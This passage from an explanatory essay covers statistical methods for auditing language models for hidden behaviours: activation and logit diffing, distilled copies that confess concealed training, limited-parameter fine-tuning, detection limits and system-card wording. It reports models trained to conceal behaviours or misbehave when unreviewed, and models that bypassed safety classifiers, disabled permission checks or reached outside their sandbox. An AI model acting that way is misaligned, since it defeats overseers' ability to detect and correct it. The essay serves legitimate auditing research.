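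They run both models on the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in training, and they keep the 100 tokens that appear most often across the 30,000 lists. A meaningless token may rise sharply in one context, but it is unlikely to do so in thousands of unrelated ones, whereas a token like "cake" may rise almost everywhere if the model was trained on documents about baking.

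The method requires logits from both models, which must split text into tokens the same way. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer. (A reward model scores another model's outputs during training.) The developers had also trained this model to hide what it had learned. The resulting list contained tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, it included "chocolate", and one claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

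This is a promising result for a single pass with no targeted questions, but a related token does not describe the behaviour. An auditor who sees "chocolate" still has to work out what the model does with it. Some matches are also loose enough to have arisen by chance, such as "math" for a claim that reward models favour responses reassuring users that maths can be difficult.

The choice of texts affects what the method finds. Spanish or multilingual text brought up names of colours, which pointed to a claim about colour words in Spanish replies. A set of school maths problems revealed a claim about writing probabilities as odds. If a behaviour depends on context, even a method that doesn't look for specific behaviours may need text from roughly the right context.

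### Reading differences in activations

Averaging can also reveal small shifts in activations. Comparing both models' activations on the same text cancels much of the variation between texts, and averaging over many texts reduces what remains. Suppose training shifts the activations by 0.05 standard deviations in some direction on every text. On one text, a detector using that direction would have an AUROC of only 0.51. The average shift over 10,000 independent texts would be five standard errors from zero.

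The same average would not reveal a shift of 5 standard deviations that occurred on only one text in 10,000, because the mean would shift by only 0.05 standard errors. So averaging makes a tiny constant deviation much easier to detect than a large rare one.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 33 models with narrow fine-tuning. The team had trained 20 of them on false facts, for example about baking. The other 13 came from other researchers and included models that give risky financial advice. The team averaged the activation difference in a middle layer over 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. To interpret the average, they inserted it into a simple prompt and looked at which tokens the model predicted. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while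 the model answered ordinary requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. With the difference added, it answered a request for a barista joke with something about cat coffee.

The team gave these results to an investigator agent, which could also question both models. Another model graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

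| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, no activation results | 39% | 1% |
| Activation results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |

The method requires access to the activations of both models. It can reveal the subject of the training even when the texts are unrelated to it, but it usually doesn't reveal the details.

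### Does a larger behavioural change leave a larger internal trace?

In one experiment by Minder and colleagues, smaller behavioural deviations came with weaker internal traces. When they trained models on fewer documents about a false fact, both the trace and the models' belief in the fact became weaker.

Adding unrelated text weakened that relationship. The team kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding only 4,000 greatly reduced the traces. With 40,000, the agent no longer achieved an average grade above 2. Belief in the false fact also declined noticeably in Llama 3.2 1B, but much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. A model can therefore keep most of a behaviour while losing most of the trace an auditor would use to find it.

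Training on ordinary conversation, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, left little or no detectable trace, even though it changes behaviour far more than training on a few false facts about cake. The team also compared fine-tuned models with the original text-continuing models, so that the difference included both the assistant training and the narrow fine-tuning, and the agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before. The size of the average activation difference seems to depend more on how uniform the training data are than on how much the behaviour changes.

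To test what causes the trace, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace's direction with those of the original model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The trace therefore appears to be a form of overfitting, in which a model trained only on documents about cake learns to predict text about cake in every context.

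Mixed training data may also help explain why some *AuditBench* models are difficult to audit. Half of the conversations used to train the transcript models were ordinary, and the activation method failed on false facts at that proportion. Kocher and colleagues compared their method, *Diff Mining*, with the activation method on mixtures ranging from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. *Diff Mining* found more relevant tokens and helped the agent more throughout that range.

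Small internal changes can also have large effects on behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studies crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary of directions for reconstructing the activations of two models. A standard crosscoder uses its limited dictionary for patterns that are common in both models, because leaving out a small or rare change adds little to the reconstruction error. It can therefore omit the directions that cause the new behaviour.

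Kassem and colleagues reserve most of the dictionary for directions that may differ between the models, and penalise failures to reconstruct the difference. They also train on replies that each model wrote to ordinary prompts, since these contain more of what fine-tuning changed. On ten fine-tuned models, the method found directions that strengthened or weakened the planted behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted them. It did about as well as the simpler averaging method, but training the dictionary took about 200 million tokens.

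In work reported on its Alignment Blog, OpenAI took a model trained to misbehave and ranked its internal features by how much their activation had changed, and separately by how much that change was estimated to affect the model's output. The second ranking contained more features that could turn the misbehaviour on or off. An auditor who starts with the largest internal changes may therefore waste time on changes that hardly affect behaviour.

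### Comparing replies and testing the explanation

An auditor without access to logits or activations can still compare what two models write. But a person or a language model asked to describe the difference between two sets of replies will usually describe one, even if it is due to chance. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) guard against this by testing each description on new replies.

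1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups of similar ones, and have both models answer every prompt.

2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of replies from one group and ask it to describe how the two models differ.

3. Show another language model this description and a new reply from the same group, without revealing which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits each model's description.

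4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain, allowing for the number of descriptions tested. The threshold aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of those accepted.

The team first compared a Gemini model instructed to adopt a personality trait with the same model without the instruction, for each of 36 traits. They ran this test four times per trait, using only prompts about other traits. In every run, at least one accepted description identified the right trait, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description. The deviations were strong, as the scores separated the two versions with an average AUROC of 0.94.

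The next test used three real modifications. One team had trained a Llama model on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in another, and a third had been trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows the share of descriptions that passed the test with each set of prompts.

| Modification | Personality and values | Unfinished sentences (BOLD) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
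|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 80% | 51% | 84% |
| Ten edited facts | 30% | 75% | 84% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0% | 20% | 4% |

Broad reasoning training produced more accepted descriptions than the attempt to forget one subject, as we would expect if larger changes are easier to detect. But when the prompts were unfinished sentences, editing ten facts produced more accepted descriptions than reasoning training did. The edited model also unexpectedly wrote about the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. Albania's capital was among the edited facts. Which modification produces the most accepted descriptions therefore depends on the prompts. Pope and colleagues also did not measure the size of each change independently, so their results do not give detection rates by size of deviation.

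The weakest accepted descriptions suggest how small a difference the procedure can detect. Their AUROCs were about 0.57 to 0.62 for a single reply. If the two sets of scores have equal spread, an AUROC of 0.57 means that their averages differ by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The procedure can detect such a weak difference because it combines many replies, but the difference must recur across a group of similar prompts. A fault that appears once in 10,000 replies would hardly affect the scores.

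Each description costs only about nine US cents. More elaborate tools do not necessarily do better. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an improved method in which a language model compares replies performed about as well as one that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into interpretable features. The language-model method also tended to find more abstract differences.

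A fixed set of prompts may miss rare differences between two models. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent instead writes its own prompts, looks for differences and checks what it finds. In the pharmacy example, such an agent could follow up a slightly odd answer about one heart drug with prompts about others.

### Training a student that conceals less

An auditor can also look for a deviation by questioning a distilled copy of the suspect model instead of the model itself. Prasanna and colleagues' copies of the *AuditBench* models, described earlier, can be used this way. The copies are trained on the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which contain more information than the text alone.

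The method relies on the copy learning about the behaviour faster than it learns to hide it. For some behaviours, confessions rose early in training and then declined, perhaps because the copy had begun to learn concealment too. Prasanna and colleagues so questioned the copy at many stages of training and used the highest confession rate. With the prompt that most encouraged disclosure, the copies confessed in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the models they had learned from.

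An auditor would therefore need fewer answers from the copies. Given three random answers to this prompt, a language model that didn't know the behaviour identified at least its general topic in 78% of attempts for the copies and 38% for the altered models. The gap narrowed with more answers, because even a model that rarely reveals its behaviour will do so eventually.

Copies can confess to a behaviour that their training replies could not have shown. The copy was trained only on single replies, and Increasing Pep appears only in longer conversations, yet the copy confessed to it in over 80% of answers, compared with 22.5% for the altered model.

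Taking the highest of many measurements could produce false alarms, so the team repeated the procedure with an unaltered model as the teacher. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, confessions never exceeded 1.5% of the copy's answers. For emotional bonding and self-promotion they reached 16.5%, so a few confessions to either behaviour would be weak evidence.

The results above are for models trained on synthetic documents and then with SFT to stop them confessing. When KTO was used in place of SFT, the confession rate rose only from 0.3% to 7%. Either these models learned to conceal more strongly, or they no longer represent their behaviour in a form that a copy can learn to report. The method also largely failed when the student was Llama 3.1 8B, which confessed in only 18% of answers after training on the same data. The auditor therefore probably needs both a student that shares the suspect model's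 original training and the means to train it.

### Measuring how easily a model learns a behaviour

Limited-parameter fine-tuning tests a suspicion that the auditor already has. A model that shows a behaviour in some unknown context should need less training to show it everywhere than a model without the behaviour. Kane and colleagues write a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and fine-tune the model on them briefly, updating only a random fraction p of its trainable parameters. They then calculate

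recovered share = behaviour score after training a fraction p of the parameters / score after training all of them

and compare the result with that of a model believed not to have the behaviour, or with the same model's result for an unrelated behaviour.

The auditor has to train only some of the parameters. With too few, no model learns anything, and with all of them, every model learns the behaviour quickly and the difference disappears. The useful range was usually between 3% and 25%, but for a behaviour in which the model completes only part of a task, the difference was greatest between 10% and 50%. An auditor therefore has to try several fractions.

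Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, did not distinguish these models from harmless controls. Fine-tuning with a limited number of parameters distinguished all five without using the trigger.

The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Another team's large search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the parameters gave a recovered share of 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. Comparisons between behaviours need care, however, because some are harder than others for any model to learn.

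The auditor only needs to guess the behaviour approximately. For the *AuditBench* model that criticises specific AI laws, training examples that argued for releasing powerful AI quickly were close enough. Across seven *AuditBench* models, the difference from ordinary Qwen3-14B was clearest with 10% to 20% of the parameters.

These were the seven models that had passed the strength check described earlier, so the test left out the weaker ones. Kane and colleagues also did not compare the method with simpler methods in a realistic audit. Their results show that the method can find a strong behaviour without its trigger, but it may not work on a behaviour that remains weak even when triggered.

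## What does an audit that finds nothing rule out?

A clean audit may mean a model has no deviation, or only that its deviation was too small for the audit to find. How much it rules out depends on the minimum detectable deviation, the smallest deviation the audit would have found with a stated probability, often 80% or 95%.

The sample-size formula given earlier also yields this figure for a comparison of two models, if the auditor fixes the number of replies and solves for the altered model's rate. The table shows the results for a normal rate of 1%, with 5% significance and 80% power.

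| Replies per model | Smallest rate in the altered model that the comparison would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | about 2.7% |
| 10,000 | about 1.4% |

Miller suggests making this calculation first, to decide whether a test is worth running. In one example, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable difference between two models' scores from 13.2% to 7.5%. Asking ten times as many independent questions, once each, would lower it further, to about 4.2%, because repeating a question doesn't reduce the variation between questions.

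### How to state a clean result

If n independent replies to one kind of prompt contain no instance of a behaviour, its rate on that kind of prompt is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the earlier 3/p rule solved for p, so 3/n is also the minimum detectable deviation of a search that stops at the first instance.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to published sets of harmful requests. Getting no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, puts the rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a known rate of harmful replies still gives none in a test.

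| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Kaur uses these figures partly to defend safety benchmarks, since even a small one can rule out a common fault. Showing that a new model has halved a 1% fault rate takes about 4,670 prompts per model for 80% power, whereas 299 clean replies are enough to show that one model's rate is below 1%.

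The 3/n rule assumes that the detector catches every instance in the sample. Suppose the pharmacy chain's auditor has reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, and also slips 50 wrong doses into their work. The reviewers catch 45 of the planted errors and find no real ones. If they would catch 90% of real errors too, the rate of wrong doses in conversations like these is below about 3/(0.9 × 3,000), or 1 in 900. The fault's actual rate is 1 in 10,000, so this bound is correct even though the model still has the fault.

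The planted wrong doses are a positive control, a case in which the auditor knows that there is something to find. Kaur recommends one for the whole procedure, in the form of a model known to have the behaviour. If a procedure finds the behaviour in a share q₁ of unsafe models and a share q₀ of acceptable ones, a clean run multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

If a set of attacks succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing therefore cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the attacks succeed on 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing cuts the odds only to two thirds. Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed on them. Even with a positive control, the auditor will overestimate q₁ if the model under audit behaves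 better when it suspects a test and the reference model doesn't.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the prompts are related. If prompts come in families of m variations and the correlation between replies within a family is ρ, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation itself for the published figure.

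The bound applies only to the kinds of prompt sampled, however large the sample. Kaur compared two test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that prompts within the test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that the test sets don't represent ordinary use. They might still represent real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

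### The behavioural shift test

An auditor checking whether a model has changed, and not just whether it ever misbehaves, can use the test Richter and colleagues applied to toxicity. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

1. Choose a function that scores each reply from 0 to 1 for the behaviour. For toxicity, the team used an existing classifier whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic.

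2. Give the original model and the current model the same prompts and score both sets of replies.

3. Start with a wealth of 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, assigns a number between −½ and ½ to every score. For each prompt, multiply the wealth by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]/exp(ε), where b is the original model's score, b′ is the current model's score and ε is the tolerance.

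4. Report a change if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false positive rate of 5%. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue with new prompts.

If the tolerance is zero and the two models' scores follow the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) are equal on average, so each bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the result after every batch and stop at any time without raising the false positive rate above 5%.

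An ordinary test doesn't allow repeated checks, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. When the team repeated a standard two-sample test after each batch, it wrongly flagged two of the three unchanged models in 2 of 24 runs each (8.3%). The betting test wrongly flagged no unchanged model in more than 1 of 24 runs (4.2%). These counts are too small to show that the betting test is better, so the case for it rests on the proof.

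Larger shifts take fewer prompts to detect. Suppose, for example, that the score is 1 if a behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and that the behaviour's rate has risen from 1% to 5%. The best fixed bet multiplies the wealth by 1.68 when only the current model shows the behaviour and by 0.32 when only the original does. The wealth then grows by about 1.5% per prompt and reaches 20 after about 200 prompts. The best bet for a rise to 2% takes about 1,700 prompts, and the best bet for a rise to 20% takes about 27. The real test takes longer because the network has to learn how to bet.

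### What the tolerance hides

With a tolerance ε above zero, the test is designed to detect only changes larger than ε. The size of a change is the largest average difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. Dividing each bet by exp(ε) makes the wealth shrink on average unless the change exceeds ε.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The team then set the test's tolerance to 0.0038, the estimated distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. With tolerances this low, the test flagged all five versions in every run of up to 4,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples to detect the more toxic ones. But with much higher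 tolerances, it consistently reported no change.

An audit can miss a large change even when its tolerance sounds reasonable. In one translation test, the tolerance was the difference that adding worked examples to the prompt made to Llama 3 70B. The examples raised its average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121. Another model, Aya-23-35B, scored 0.123 without them, over 50% higher than Llama's original score, but the test reported no difference in any of ten runs of up to 600 samples.

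The tolerance also hides rare behaviours, however severe. If a model has changed on a share p of prompts, the distance can't exceed p, because the network's outputs differ by at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.0038, a behaviour that affects fewer than 0.38% of prompts counts as no change, and the test is designed to flag it no more than 5% of the time. The pharmacy model's wrong dose would have to be about 38 times as common to exceed the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the test would eventually find the wrong dose. Each instance can at most double the wealth, so the auditor would need at least five, which would take about 50,000 conversations.

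Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors. They also found that their distance estimates kept rising as they trained the network on more data, so a tolerance of 0.0038 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of toxicity.

An auditor who wants to claim that two models behave alike needs an equivalence test, because an ordinary comparison that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least some margin, and the auditor looks for evidence that they don't. If both models actually show a behaviour 1% of the time, the auditor needs about 1,700 replies from each to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than one percentage point. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out rules for checking claims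 that compressing a model leaves its accuracy unchanged. Under these rules, a claim is labelled "underpowered for its own assertion" if the study used fewer questions than an equivalence test would need, usually with a margin of two percentage points. The label doesn't mean that the claim is false.

### The cost of searching widely

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may test for many behaviours. With 100 independent tests at 5% significance, an unaltered model will fail about five, and it has a 99.4% chance of failing at least one. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05%. The observed difference must then exceed 3.48 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the sample size for each behaviour grows by a factor of

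(3.48 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.4

Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 670 replies per model when an audit tests for 100 behaviours, compared with 280 when it tests for one. If the auditor can't collect more replies, the smallest detectable difference grows by roughly half. The number of replies needed per behaviour rises slowly after that, and a search for 10,000 behaviours needs only 3.7 times as many per behaviour as a search for one. If one set of replies can serve for all 100 behaviours, the whole audit is 2.4 times as large as an audit for one behaviour, but if each behaviour needs its own prompts, it is about 240 times as large.

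*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) shows the effect in a real search for biases that language models don't mention. For most models, it tests 30 to 190 concepts, such as the use of Spanish, and applies the Bonferroni correction. The 52 biases it detected changed outcomes by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The smallest appeared only in experiments with larger samples or a less severe correction, so the other experiments could easily have missed biases of that size.

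Pope and colleagues use a less strict correction that limits the share of accepted findings that are false, rather than the chance of any false finding. This suits a search whose results someone will check. Richter and colleagues' test can also take scores for several behaviours at once, but it then applies a single tolerance to all of them. They suggest running separate tests with a Bonferroni correction if an auditor wants a different tolerance for each behaviour.

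### Base rates

The meaning of a flag or a clean result also depends on how common altered models are. Suppose 1% of models have been altered to have a hidden behaviour, and an audit flags 80% of those and 5% of normal models. Among 1,000 models, it flags 8 of the 10 altered ones and about 50 of the 990 normal ones, so only about 14% of the flagged models are altered.

A clean result from this audit is more informative. Of the roughly 942 models it doesn't flag, 2 are altered, so the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour falls from 1% to 0.2%. This holds only for behaviours that the audit catches 80% of the time. The table keeps the false positive rate the same and varies the sensitivity, which one would expect to depend on the size of the deviation.

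| Share of altered models flagged | Share of flags that are real | Chance that an unflagged model is altered |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.95% |

In the last row, a clean result barely changes the probability that a model has been altered. A second audit of the flagged models helps if its errors are independent of the first audit's. With a sensitivity of 80%, about 72% of models flagged twice would then be altered. But the errors often won't be independent, since a harmless quirk that sets off a detector once will probably do so again.

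### Testing detectors on deviations of graded strength

Most published tests report one detection rate for a set of planted behaviours, and those behaviours are usually fairly blatant. Suppose a detector has a separation of 3 on such cases and so catches 75% of them at a 1% false positive rate. If separation is proportional to strength, a behaviour one third as strong has a separation of 1, and the same detector catches 9%. But separation isn't always proportional to strength, so an auditor can't predict from the published rate alone how well the detector will do on a subtle behaviour.

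In a better test, the developer would plant each behaviour at several strengths, for instance by varying the share of training examples that show it. They would measure how often each version shows the behaviour in ordinary use and how severe the instances are, then run the detector on every version with the same threshold. Plotting detection rate against strength would show the minimum detectable deviation for that behaviour, which is the strength at which detection reaches 80%. The plot would also show any range in which detection gets worse as the behaviour gets stronger.

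Each point on the curve needs many runs. If a detector succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, its true success rate could be from 56% to 94%. The test also needs many unaltered models, because a detector that flags none of 20 could still have a false positive rate of 14%.

The main objection is that planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones, so a curve for one kind may not apply to the other. Pope and colleagues' results support this. Their accepted descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.94 for planted personality traits, but only about 0.63 to 0.74 for models with edited facts or reasoning training. If the scores have equal spread, the planted traits produced a separation 2.4 to 5 times as large. The two experiments used different models, which may account for some of the gap.

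Varying the strength of planted behaviours answers part of this objection, because a developer can make them as weak as natural ones, though not the same in kind. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave readable internal traces, so success on planted behaviours is weak evidence of success on natural ones. Failure is more informative, because a detector that misses a weak planted behaviour despite those traces probably can't be relied on to find a natural one of the same strength. The exception is a planted behaviour that developers have trained the model to conceal, which may be harder to find than a natural one.

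### How developers word negative findings

Developers publish the results of their own audits in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In an initial review of nine such disclosures, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the nine described how far the trials depended on each other.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. Its executive summary reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. For more serious behaviours, such as sandbagging and long-term strategic deception, it reports that monitoring "did not find any instances". The summary gives neither the number of completions monitored nor the share of instances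 that monitoring would catch, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on how often they occur. If Anthropic had monitored a million completions and would have caught every instance, the limit would be about 3 in a million. If it would have caught one instance in a hundred, the limit would be about 3 in 10,000.

The card gives enough detail elsewhere for such a calculation. Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions on web pages could take control of Fable 5.1, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. With the strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If each attempt counts as a separate trial, the success rate is below 0.27%. If each scenario counts as one trial, the share of scenarios in which an attack can succeed is below 2.7%. The second figure is safer because attempts in the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded,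 all in 10 scenarios, whereas independent successes would have been spread across about 26. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, which Anthropic had developed against an older model.

Anthropic also reports that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which the model read files outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). These incidents are a small test of whether the audit detects natural behaviours, and it missed them. In the card, Anthropic lists multi-agent scenarios and very long tasks as areas that its automated audit covers thinly. A clean result therefore means little in those areas, although this isn't a numerical limit on what the audit could miss.

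The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, uses similar wording. Anthropic has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak and sees "no indication" that the model can develop new kinds of cyberattack. The summary gives no detection limit for either statement.

When Anthropic expresses confidence about undetected problems, it tends to use words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report mainly claims that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is unlikely to exist. It also lists as a limitation that this kind may be harder to find than Anthropic expects.

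An audit result is easier to interpret when it includes a rate and a sample size. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. If each model ran every scenario once and the results were independent, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect between rates near 3% would be about 1.6 percentage points. The test therefore shows a clear improvement on Mythos 5.1 but can't establish whether Mythos 5.2 is better or worse than Opus 5.5.

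Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, running more test scenarios gives a more precise estimate of how often it deviates in tests, but the rate in real use could still be much higher.
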